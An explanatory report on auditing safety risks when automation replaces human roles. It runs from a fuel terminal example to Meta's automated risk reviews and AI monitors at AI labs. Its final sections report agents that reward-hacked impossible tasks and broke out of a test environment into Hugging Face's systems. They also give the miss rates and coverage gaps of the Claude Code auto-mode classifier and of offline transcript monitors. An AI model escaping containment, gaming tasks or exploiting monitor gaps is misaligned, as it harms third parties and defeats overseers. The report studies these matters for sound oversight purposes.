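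The last row appears only if the team thinks of the technician. In STPA, they might do so when they list the losses or when they draw the officer's arrows. A team that thinks only about fire and draws only the duties in the written procedure will miss her. STPA also doesn't show how often anything in the table would happen, so the terminal could not use it alone to score a row in the risk register.

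### Which method works best?

Few studies compare these methods on the same automated system with the people who would use them. One exception is a University of Queensland study, *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues. In 2021 they held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Each workshop covered one system: driverless trucks at a surface mine, automated coal cutting underground, or a coal processing plant with remote control.

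Each group tried FMECA, STPA, HAZID and Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER) for about 75 minutes each. HAZID is a familiar, loosely structured discussion of what could go wrong. In SAfER, the team considers the different ways people might respond in practice, such as following the procedure, copying a colleague, guessing or doing nothing. A team using SAfER at the terminal would probably identify the risk that the supervisor waits for a second alert before getting out of bed.

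After two of the workshops, the participants rated each method from 1 to 5.

| Method | Easy to learn | Effective overall |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

SAfER was rated the most effective, but the differences between the methods are too small to justify choosing one over another. No more than five people in each workshop answered each question after trying the methods. With eight people, two rating SAfER one point higher would be enough to produce roughly the 0.26 gap between SAfER and FMECA. No group completed a full SAfER analysis.

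The ratings also measure what people thought of the methods, not how many real dangers each method found. Hassall and colleagues did examine the workshop results and observed that all four methods identified similar information. This may be partly because the groups always used the methods in the same order, starting with HAZID and ending with STPA, so by the afternoon they could reuse dangers they had thought of in the morning.

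The participants' comments are more useful than their scores. They found HAZID easy, but said it relies on past experience, which is a problem for a new system. They had trouble applying FMECA to people instead of equipment. They liked STPA's diagram because drawing it together helped them agree on how the system worked.

Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and suggested combining parts of several. For a new system, a team would draw the STPA diagram, use it to list failures for an FMECA, then apply a refined SAfER to the people involved. They had not tested this combination, but it would suit the terminal. The diagram would show that the arrow to the technician is missing, and the FMECA would provide the likelihoods that STPA lacks.

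### STPA for AI systems

Mylius tried STPA on a published plan for using an AI agent inside an AI company. Developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, he writes, but don't describe a systematic method of identifying hazards. His diagram included both people and software, so the analysis covered unsafe human actions as well as software faults. These actions included a reviewer wrongly approving the agent's work and a team waiting too long to shut the system down.

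He concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and recommended it as a complement to existing safety work. This is plausible, but it is based on a worked example in which he took 18 hazards from an existing analysis, concentrated on one, and examined four unsafe actions in detail. Testing whether STPA works better than a workshop would require giving the same plan to two separate teams, one using each method, and comparing their lists.

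The analysis need not take a prohibitive amount of work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. According to the published account, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He also expects that language models can do more of the analysis because STPA follows fixed steps, though someone would still have to supply the information about the technician.

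### Running the officer and the software together

Hazard analysis lists possible failures. To learn how often they happen, the terminal could run the software alongside the officer for a few months, a practice called parallel running. HSE advises assessing the risks of making a change as well as the risks of the resulting arrangement. Parallel running reduces the risks of making the change, because the officer is still there while everybody learns how the software behaves.

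The officer should not see the software's alerts during this period, because the trial would then measure an officer working with software, which the managers do not plan to have. The alerts could go to a third person, who steps in if the officer does not react quickly.

Suppose that in three months the terminal records the following small spills and wisps of vapour.

| | Software noticed | Software missed |
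|---|---|---|
| Officer noticed | 24 | 8 |
| Officer missed | 12 | Unknown |

The terminal can estimate how many events both the officer and the software missed. The software detected 24 of the 32 events that the officer noticed, or 75%. If it also detected 75% of the events the officer missed, and that came to 12 events, then the officer missed 16 in total and the software missed 4 of those. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

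The estimate of 4 is too low if the officer and the camera system tend to miss the same events, such as leaks in fog. The eight events that only the officer noticed are also worth examining one by one. If the officer smelled five of them in places without a camera, there is a gap in coverage that better software would not fix.

A less obvious weakness of parallel running is that the officer still stops unsteady drivers and visits the far pump, so nobody notices that the software does neither. The terminal could end the parallel run with a few nights when the supervisor runs the site from home and the officer stays only as a backup. The officer would write down each time they would normally have stepped in, and would still step in when safety required it.

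Brabazon and Conlin's ladder for managing change puts this kind of transition on its second-highest rung. To reach that rung, a site must also reverse the change if the transition shows that the change is likely to compromise safety. The terminal could reverse the change only if it had not yet dismissed the officer.

### How many planted tests are enough?

Real leaks may be too rare for parallel running to reveal much about them. The terminal can stage its own events instead, such as the theatrical smoke releases it already plans as a monthly test. If the monitor detects every release, the managers will want to know how much confidence that result justifies.

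Suppose the monitor misses a share p of such events. The chance that it detects n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a miss, the approximate 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

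| Tests without a miss | Upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 22.1% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

A monitor that misses more than a fifth of leaks could therefore pass every monthly test for a year. The monthly test is still worth doing because it reveals an outage, but it provides little information about the miss rate. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of leaks, the terminal would need 60 successes in a row, or five years of monthly tests.

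Even a monitor that misses only 1% of events has about a 45% chance of missing at least one in 60 tests. After one miss in n tests, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the terminal would need about 95 tests in total to show a miss rate below 5%. The managers should decide on the number of tests beforehand, because the calculation no longer holds if they start again after each miss until they get 60 successes.

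The tests also have to resemble the real danger. Sixty releases beside pump 6 on clear nights would not show whether the software can detect a leak in fog or behind tank 3. Smoke may also be easier to see than fuel vapour. The terminal could test the software more cheaply on several hundred recordings of real leaks, but that would not test the phone or the supervisor. A sensible programme would use recordings to measure the software and a smaller number of staged releases, at random places and times, to test the software, phone and supervisor together. The terminal should also run some of the releases while the officer is still in charge, for comparison.

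### A controlled trial in breast screening

The strongest test is a randomised trial of the old arrangement against the new one. The MASAI trial tested a change of this kind in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, either to this double reading or to a process in which AI software first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It therefore replaced the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still read every examination.

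In the trial, screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are cancers that the readers missed, and doctors find them without relying on the monitor.

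The Lancet published that result in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases). The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial thus met its aim of showing that the new arrangement was not worse by more than a preset margin, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

MASAI compared two complete arrangements, which makes it much more informative than a test of software on stored images. If the second radiologist had been helping to find cancers in a way nobody had listed, losing that help should have affected the number of interval cancers. That number would not reflect other losses, such as fewer chances for junior radiologists to learn by reading alongside experienced ones. The trial used one software product in one country and did not test AI reading without a radiologist. It also covered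 only one round of screening, so it can't show how well radiologists would read after ten years of relying on the software.

A fuel company could not copy this design with fires as the outcome. On the invented figures for the terminal, 100 sites that kept their officers would have about 2.4 fires in a year and 100 sites that replaced them would have about 9, so the trial would cause six or seven extra fires. The company could randomise the planted tests instead, drawing lots to decide whether the officer or the supervisor runs the site each night, with the officer on standby on the supervisor's nights. It would then compare how long the response team waits for a call between the two sets of nights.

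## How internal audit can find what the register omits

Suppose the terminal's managers had used none of these methods. The software took over on 10 January, somebody edited row T-07 to read "night monitoring in place", and the review on 1 March left the residual score at 4. In April an internal auditor arrives to check how well the terminal manages its risks.

### Checking in the other direction

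The auditor could start with the register and test what it contains. At the University of Queensland, local staff carry out safety audits based on the risks in their own unit's register, while the central safety division and outside auditors carry out others. Starting with the register uses limited time well if the register is complete. At the terminal, the auditor would pick row T-07, inspect the gas alarms' test certificates, confirm that the software was running and report that the controls were in place. The audit would miss the technician at the far pump, because she isn't in any row.

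Financial auditors check that the goods in a company's accounts exist by picking entries and looking for the goods in the warehouse. However many entries they test, this check cannot reveal goods that nobody entered, so they also pick goods in the warehouse and look for the entries. Internal auditors can look for risks missing from a register in the same way, by starting with the work that people used to do and checking for matching entries.

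The choice of audit criteria matters for the same reason. Southern Cross University defines audit criteria as the requirements an auditor compares the evidence against. If the criterion is that every row has an owner, a control and a review date, a register with a missing row can pass. The auditor needs a different criterion, such as "every duty of a safety role that has ended has a new owner, or a recorded decision to drop it".

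### From the roster to the register

An audit built on that criterion has four steps. First, the auditor compares old and new rosters and job descriptions to list every safety role that ended or changed in the past year. Payroll is a good cross-check because employees complain quickly if it leaves them out. It doesn't cover contractors such as hired guards, so the auditor should also check suppliers' invoices. The list should include posts that kept their title but lost a colleague, moved off site or gained a second job. For example, Uber's drivers kept their post after the merger, but their job became harder.

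Software could help with this step. *Human Capital Risk in an AI World* (Diamante, Chan and London, 2026) lists unexplained role changes among the warning signs that AI can reveal to internal auditors. Its checklist for auditors also includes an inventory of the AI tools an organisation uses to monitor and manage its staff. A similar inventory of tools that took over work from staff would give the terminal's auditor a second way to identify the watch officer's role.

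In the second step, the auditor finds every control and procedure that names each role. At the terminal, the auditor searches the register, the alarm procedure, the emergency plan, contact lists, permits for night work and the contractor induction. The search has to include "night cover" and "site staff" as well as "watch officer". The auditor can then use old shift logs and a conversation with the former officer to identify some of the duties that no procedure mentions.

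The third step matches each duty to a change record and a register row. The result might look like this.

| Officer's duty | Where the auditor found it | Who does it now | Assessed before the change? | In the register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on gas alarms | Alarm procedure | Supervisor at home | The software only | T-07, with the old score |
| Call the response team | Emergency plan, which still names the officer | Supervisor at home | No | T-07, with the old score |
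| Unlock the gate for fire engines | Emergency plan | Nobody | No | No |
| Check on lone workers | Shift logs, which end on 9 January | Nobody | No | No |
| Clean the camera lenses | Conversation with the officer | Nobody | No | No |

A gap in the table may be acceptable. If the fire brigade can now open the gate with a code, nobody needs to unlock it, and the auditor only has to check that someone considered this. Dirty lenses probably don't need their own row either.

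The terminal has one role to check, but a large company might have changed 200. Its auditor could check a random sample of 25. If managers had left a tenth of the changes unassessed, the sample would include at least one unassessed change more than 90% of the time.

The fourth step is to test the replacement while it is operating, including at night and at weekends. The documents and memories the auditor has compared so far can show that somebody has a duty, but not that they can perform it. The auditor agrees the tests with the terminal manager and the response team but doesn't tell the supervisor when they will happen. On five nights, someone releases theatrical smoke beside a randomly chosen camera. On a sixth, a technician lies still by the far pump while a colleague watches over her from a distance.

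Suppose the supervisor calls the response team within two minutes on three nights, after 14 minutes on the fourth and not at all on the fifth. That night, nobody comes for the technician, and the auditor ends the test after an hour. Five releases are far too few to estimate how often the arrangement fails, but the auditor can still report that a control the managers rely on failed twice in a week.

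### The finding

Auditors usually divide a finding into what should happen, what does happen, why the two differ and the possible consequences, followed by the action managers have agreed to take. A finding for the terminal might read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What should happen | Managers assess any change that could affect a major hazard before they make it, and keep the risk register accurate. |
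| What happened | The terminal removed the night watch officer on 10 January. Managers assessed the new software but not the officer's other duties. Nobody now checks on lone workers at night or unlocks the gate for the fire brigade. In five night tests, the supervisor called the response team within two minutes only three times. |
| Cause | Neither the staffing form nor the IT form asks about safety duties, and nobody consulted the officer. |
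| Possible consequences | An injured technician could lie undiscovered until morning. Vapour could ignite before anyone acts. The score for T-07 still counts an officer who has left. |
| Agreed action | No lone work at night, from today, until a tested alarm device is in use. A second person on call, gate access for the fire brigade and a new score for T-07 within two weeks. |
| Owner | Terminal manager |

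To stay independent, the auditor leaves the new score and the choice of device to the managers and the safety department.

Internal audits have found problems like these. The South African fuel company FFS (2025) reported that its internal auditors had found two sites unprepared for a major fire, equipped only with extinguishers unsuited to the risk. They also found that new safety officers had received a poor handover and that nobody could prove that some staff training had taken place. Some earlier faults remained uncorrected, and some had recurred. The terminal's auditor should therefore return at night and repeat the tests before closing the finding.

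### What the standards ask for

The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, in effect since January 2025, require the head of internal audit to base the audit plan on a documented assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks. The head of internal audit must repeat that assessment at least once a year and update the plan as operations, systems and controls change. Management's risk register can inform the assessment, but the head of internal audit is responsible for it.

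Two other documents, both from COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies, are mainly for managers. The first is COSO's current framework for enterprise risk management, published in 2017. One of its 20 principles is to identify and assess substantial changes. The second, a 2021 paper, applies the framework to AI. But a director may not consider a change to one night post substantial.

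ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management, is more directly relevant to the officer. It warns that treating a risk can introduce new risks, which the organisation then has to manage. The terminal's software treats the risk that tired staff will miss leaks, so a manager who follows ISO 31000 should ask what new risks the software brings. But the guideline sets no requirements.

None of the three prescribes comparing roles with register rows. An auditor could justify the comparison under any of them, and would probably have to, because it takes longer than checking a list.

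### Indicators between audits

If the auditor comes once a year, the supervisor's phone could be on silent for months before an audit finds it. Managers can watch for such problems between audits with leading indicators, which YHEC's *Scoping Review of Leading Indicators* (2024) defines as proactive measures that can predict current or future safety performance. Three are useful for an automated monitor, though each can mislead.

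| Indicator | How it can mislead | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| Alert response time | An alert that nobody answers has no response time, so it drops out of the average | Share of all alerts that someone answers within two minutes |
| Monitor downtime | Software that analyses a frozen picture counts as working | Hours of known downtime at night, and days since each camera last passed a test |
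| Number of manual drills | Ten easy drills by day look better than one hard drill at night | Share of standby staff who have run the site without the software, at night, in the past six months |

Leaving unanswered alerts out of the average response time can make a worse month look better. Suppose the software sends 20 alerts in March. The supervisor answers 18 after one minute each and never answers the other two, so the average is one minute. In April the software again sends 20 alerts, and the supervisor answers 18 after one minute each and the other two after 30 minutes each. The average rises to 3.9 minutes, although April was the better month. The share of all alerts answered within two minutes is less misleading, because it is 90% in both months.

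Downtime needs a similar conversion. A supplier's promise of 99% uptime allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. If failures are spread evenly, about 44 of those hours fall within the terminal's 4,380 night hours, but all 88 could fall at night.

An indicator also needs a threshold at which somebody must act. For instance, the terminal might stop night loading whenever a camera has gone more than a week without passing a test. The auditor should recalculate the figures from the alarm and telephone logs instead of accepting the supplier's monthly report.

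### Do audits make anyone safer?

Organisations rely heavily on safety audits, but Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) note in *How audits fail according to accident investigations* that comparatively little research has studied how well audits perform. Their *Audit masquerade* (2024) examined 327 corrective actions, the tasks that audits give an organisation to fix a problem. Hutchinson discussed the paper on the podcast The Safety of Work, where he said that some audits were "very poorly calibrated" to exploring day-to-day work. The podcast's notes describe a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety.

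He also warned that audits can "fail silently". They share this weakness with the terminal's software, because an audit that misses a danger produces the same clean report as an audit of a safe site.

Other studies have also found audits that focus on paperwork. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes a field test in which auditors checked 144 items across 12 construction activities. Of the 44 deviations they recorded, 40 were for inadequate documentation, partly because the checklists called for documents where observation and interviews could not settle whether a safeguard was adequate.

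In their case study in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes found that the companies managed safety largely through the experience of people doing the work, with little formal procedure, while external auditors concentrated on formal documents and evidence from higher levels of the organisation. The watch officer's visits to the technician were an example of safety managed through experience.

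This evidence is also limited, because a count of corrective actions shows what auditors asked for but not how many accidents the audits prevented. Some administrative actions are also worthwhile. For example, adding a second telephone number to the emergency plan could save someone's life if the supervisor's phone is off.

Some evidence also supports audits. ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator, found that some light rail operators had inadequate risk assessments or could not produce them. Its staff could notice a missing document because they knew that one should exist. Hospital boards told Gelderen et al. (2017) that internal audits helped them identify patient safety problems. Interviews and site visits picked up "soft signals", such as poor communication, but the boards complained that these signals did not appear in the written reports and that audits were infrequent. A survey described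 in Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* recorded only opinions, but about 86% of respondents thought internal auditing was effective, and most thought that audits uncovered major hazards previously unknown at the site.

These results support changing what auditors examine more than they support abandoning audits. Comparing roles with register rows could also become a paperwork exercise, since three of its four steps mainly involve documents. If the terminal manager responded to the finding only by adding a row about lone workers, the technician would be in as much danger as before, even though the register would be more accurate.

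### Meta automates its risk reviewers

The terminal's auditor is a person who checks a machine. In some organisations, a machine is also taking over the work of assessing risk.

Until shortly before May 2025, human reviewers at Meta did almost all the work of assessing whether new features could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content, according to the NPR report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. NPR also reported that an AI system would handle most approvals, even for critical changes to algorithms and new safety features.

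Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" listing the risks the AI has identified and the requirements the team must meet before launch, according to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*. Previously, risk assessors had to approve each update before the team could release it. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but not by default, and the product team decides whether to request a review, as NPR explained.

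Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". This aim is reasonable, because a reviewer who no longer has to approve a new button colour has more time for a feature that shares teenagers' locations. A large company also releases so many updates that tired reviewers might approve some with little thought.

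The plan depends on sorting the updates correctly. The documents NPR saw included youth risk and AI safety among the areas for automation. Meta could be right that many changes in those areas are minor, but someone has to check that first, and the software starts from the product team's answers. If the team hasn't realised that a feature could reveal where a child lives, it may honestly answer that there is no such risk, and the software may then never send the feature to a person who would have noticed.

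Critics also raised concerns about expertise and motives. One told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts". A former Meta executive warned of higher risks (TechRepublic, *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, 2025). Uber had a similar problem when its head of testing operations was also responsible for questioning the safety of those operations.

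In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation meant it needed fewer people there. An auditor who started from the old job descriptions would find that the reviewers could also stop a launch, and would ask who can do that now. Someone who started from the register could easily miss this, because a control such as "every product receives a privacy review before launch" would still be true if software did all the reviews.

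A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to conduct privacy reviews of its products, according to *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* (Ha, 2025). Meta's plan to automate many of these reviews makes an exception for the European Union, where legal requirements are stricter, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. If the same feature goes through human review in Europe and automated review elsewhere, Meta could compare the risks that each review found.

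The 90% figure, like TikTok's 97%, is the share of the work that software does. It doesn't measure how many harmful updates the software approves, or how many the reviewers used to approve. To estimate the first number, an auditor could give experienced reviewers a random sample of updates that the software had classed as low risk, without telling them its decision. If they found no serious mistakes in 300 updates, that would suggest an error rate below about 1%, by the 3/n rule. Meta could do this only while it still employed people with enough experience to judge the updates.

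### When auditors use AI

Auditors have begun to automate some of their own work. The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates the firms that audit company accounts, advises their technical teams on language models and AI agents in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). Internal auditors have a different job, but they could use the same tools and make the same mistakes.

The FRC describes three risks. The tool's output may be deficient, people may misuse a good output, and the firm's methods may rely on the tool more than auditing standards allow. Firms can reduce the first risk by designing the tool carefully, testing and certifying it before use, training and governing the staff who use it, and having people review its work. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole is still less likely to miss something important.

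In one of its examples, which closely fits the terminal, an auditor asks an AI tool to assess a series of controls one by one and combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that the controls share, so it may overstate how well they work together. A tool that assessed the three original controls in row T-07 separately might rate them all as good and overlook that two of them depended on the watch officer.

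How much a person should check depends on the task. In one hypothetical case, a tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. In another, a tool picks higher-risk contracts for testing, and nobody reviews each of its choices. The FRC warns that auditors may then wrongly believe they have no responsibility for the contracts the tool did not pick. Auditors should watch for signs that those contracts are riskier than expected.

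The guidance also suggests that a reviewer who receives an AI-generated list of risks might draw up their own for comparison. This could help reveal omissions, which are hard to spot on somebody else's list, and would work best if the reviewer wrote their list before reading the AI's. At the terminal, a person who had just spoken to the watch officer might write down "technician", which a tool given only the procedures would miss.

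Another suggestion is to have one language model review another's work, because different models may have different biases. That may catch some errors, but the studies of correlated mistakes are a strong reason to measure the benefit before relying on it. The FRC also says that firms may choose to release a new tool to a few teams first, and that those teams often perform the alternative procedures in full alongside it, a form of parallel running.

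The FRC recommends monitoring a tool in use and gives examples of reasons to certify it again, including a significant update, a new purpose, poor performance and the passage of time. The examples do not include the departure of the people who review the tool's output, but a firm that relied on expert reviewers when it certified a tool should add that reason.

The guidance mentions that human expertise may erode as AI tools take over more work, but sets this aside to focus on the quality of individual audits. A firm could check for erosion by having some teams carry out a procedure without the tool each year and comparing their results with those from earlier years. The terminal's night drill with the software off serves the same purpose for its standby staff.

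## AI monitors at AI laboratories and what their risk reports say about them

AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, use AI monitors to watch other AI systems, whereas the fuel terminal's software would watch cameras and gas alarms. These monitors mostly watch the work of agents, which can write code, run commands and search the web for hours at a time.

Laboratories and their customers have handed four human tasks wholly or partly to AI.

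| Task | What a person did | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an agent's actions | Accepted or refused each proposed command | Blocks commands it classes as dangerous | Decide when the monitor keeps blocking the agent; review high-stakes changes |
| Read transcripts, the records of an agent's work | Noticed odd behaviour while using the model | Reads transcripts afterwards and flags suspicious ones | Judge the flagged transcripts and decide what to do |
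| Review code | Read each change | Writes a change and checks it | Review the finished change |
| Grade evaluations | Marked the model's work | Scores the work, often against a written scale | Choose the scale and interpret the scores |

In the second row, unlike the others, the AI monitor mostly does work that nobody did before, because no laboratory ever employed enough people to read every transcript. In the first row, it takes over a decision that a person used to make.

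### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic. It originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. Users could also switch the requests off, and then nobody checked the agent's actions.

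In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) makes most of these decisions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the user's project folder, which the user can review later. The classifier checks the rest in two stages. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines only what the first stage flagged.

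Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from actions its agents actually attempted. The sample has only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

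If dangerous actions were as rare as in the earlier example (one in 10,000), a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would still mean about 48 mistaken blocks for each correct one. Anthropic deals with this by sending the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to do the job. The user must step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A mistaken block therefore means one retry for the agent, whereas a false alarm at the terminal wakes the supervisor.

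Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched the requests off, but "arguably a regression" for people who read each one carefully. It also advised against using the mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

The approval requests also showed the user what the agent was doing, a function that a list of duties could easily omit. A user who approved 50 commands in an afternoon, even carelessly, probably had some idea of where the work was going. In auto mode, the user may see only the finished result.

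### Would the user have caught it?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

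Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the danger, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands (11.0%). If every command had also needed the tester's approval, 110 (10.4%) would still have gone through. Adding this kind of human reviewer would have prevented six more dangerous commands, while constantly interrupting the user.

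The table also gives a rare measurement of how much human testers' misses overlap with an AI monitor's. The correlation is about 0.09, far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models on one test. The testers' misses were nearly independent of the classifier's, but the testers missed so many commands that this independence added very little protection. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, although the second figure rests on six cases.

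Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on routine approvals, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own, and Anthropic both designed the study and sells the product. However, its data on real customers point the same way, with users approving 97% of requests to run a command. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people use their judgement when they get a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

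Anthropic's other evidence is more mixed. Its safety systems flagged some sessions from May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the sessions, and because only flagged sessions were counted, the percentages don't show how common such actions were overall.

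Two outside companies also tested auto mode. Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples and helped cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile text in a web page or file could take control of the agent, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But they were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and if repeats tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to 4%. Anthropic's latest models also resisted almost all the attacks without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

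In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. A user who asks an agent to arrange a refund may face different risks than a programmer does, so a company that adopts the new default should also want figures for that kind of work.

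### Reading transcripts afterwards

Laboratories also use agents for their own research, including work on safety and on training new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains how laboratories watch these agents for sabotage or other harmful behaviour. After an agent has acted, an AI model reads the transcript and flags anything suspicious, and human reviewers then judge the flagged transcripts. GovAI calls this offline monitoring because it doesn't intercept anything in real time.

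An offline monitor cannot stop the first harmful action, so its value depends on how soon somebody reads the alert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates real-time oversight, which can halt a single action, from systemic oversight, which is a search for patterns over days or weeks that leads to changes in the system. Offline monitoring can support systemic oversight even when it is too slow for real-time oversight.

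Anthropic and OpenAI test their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to include actions a harmful agent might take. These transcripts serve the same purpose as the theatrical smoke in the terminal. According to GovAI, these are the only two companies known to have published anything about how their offline monitoring works, and outsiders still can't judge how effective that monitoring is.

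Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. The share of attacks that someone acts on could therefore be much lower than the share detected, as with the terminal's alerts.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The estimate from the terminal's parallel run had the same weakness.

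GovAI recommends that companies publish five things:

- the share of agents' work that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the delay between an attack and its detection
- evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones

The first and fourth matter a great deal in OpenAI's most serious incident so far.

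### Who noticed OpenAI's agents, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they show when somebody could have stepped in.

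| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool | Unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call responders advised that stopping the run was not required |
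| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems | The failure of a shared software service | Staff took the service offline and made repairs; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its systems | It cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security monitoring tool | Unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

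Hugging Face contained the attack by cutting off access two days after the agents entered its production systems, according to the date Dubach gives on a personal website. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after that entry, and about eight weeks after its staff had first seen an agent doing something similar. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.

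Before the incident, OpenAI had AI monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding, but OpenAI did not run them on these evaluations. This was a coverage gap like the one at JPMorgan, and more accurate monitors would not have closed it.

OpenAI left some safeguards off because it wanted to measure how capable the models were, and a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions would have hidden that. This reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads the transcripts, because reading them wouldn't have changed the agents' scores.

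OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the test is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that nobody had studied beforehand.

Paging someone would have helped only if the right response followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June the alert worked, and the people who investigated it correctly traced it to the evaluation. They then advised that the run could continue.

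The most important change may therefore be that OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Somebody must now justify continuing the activity, rather than justify stopping it, as in June. This is a better arrangement when an officer is tired, unsure or worried about interrupting expensive work.

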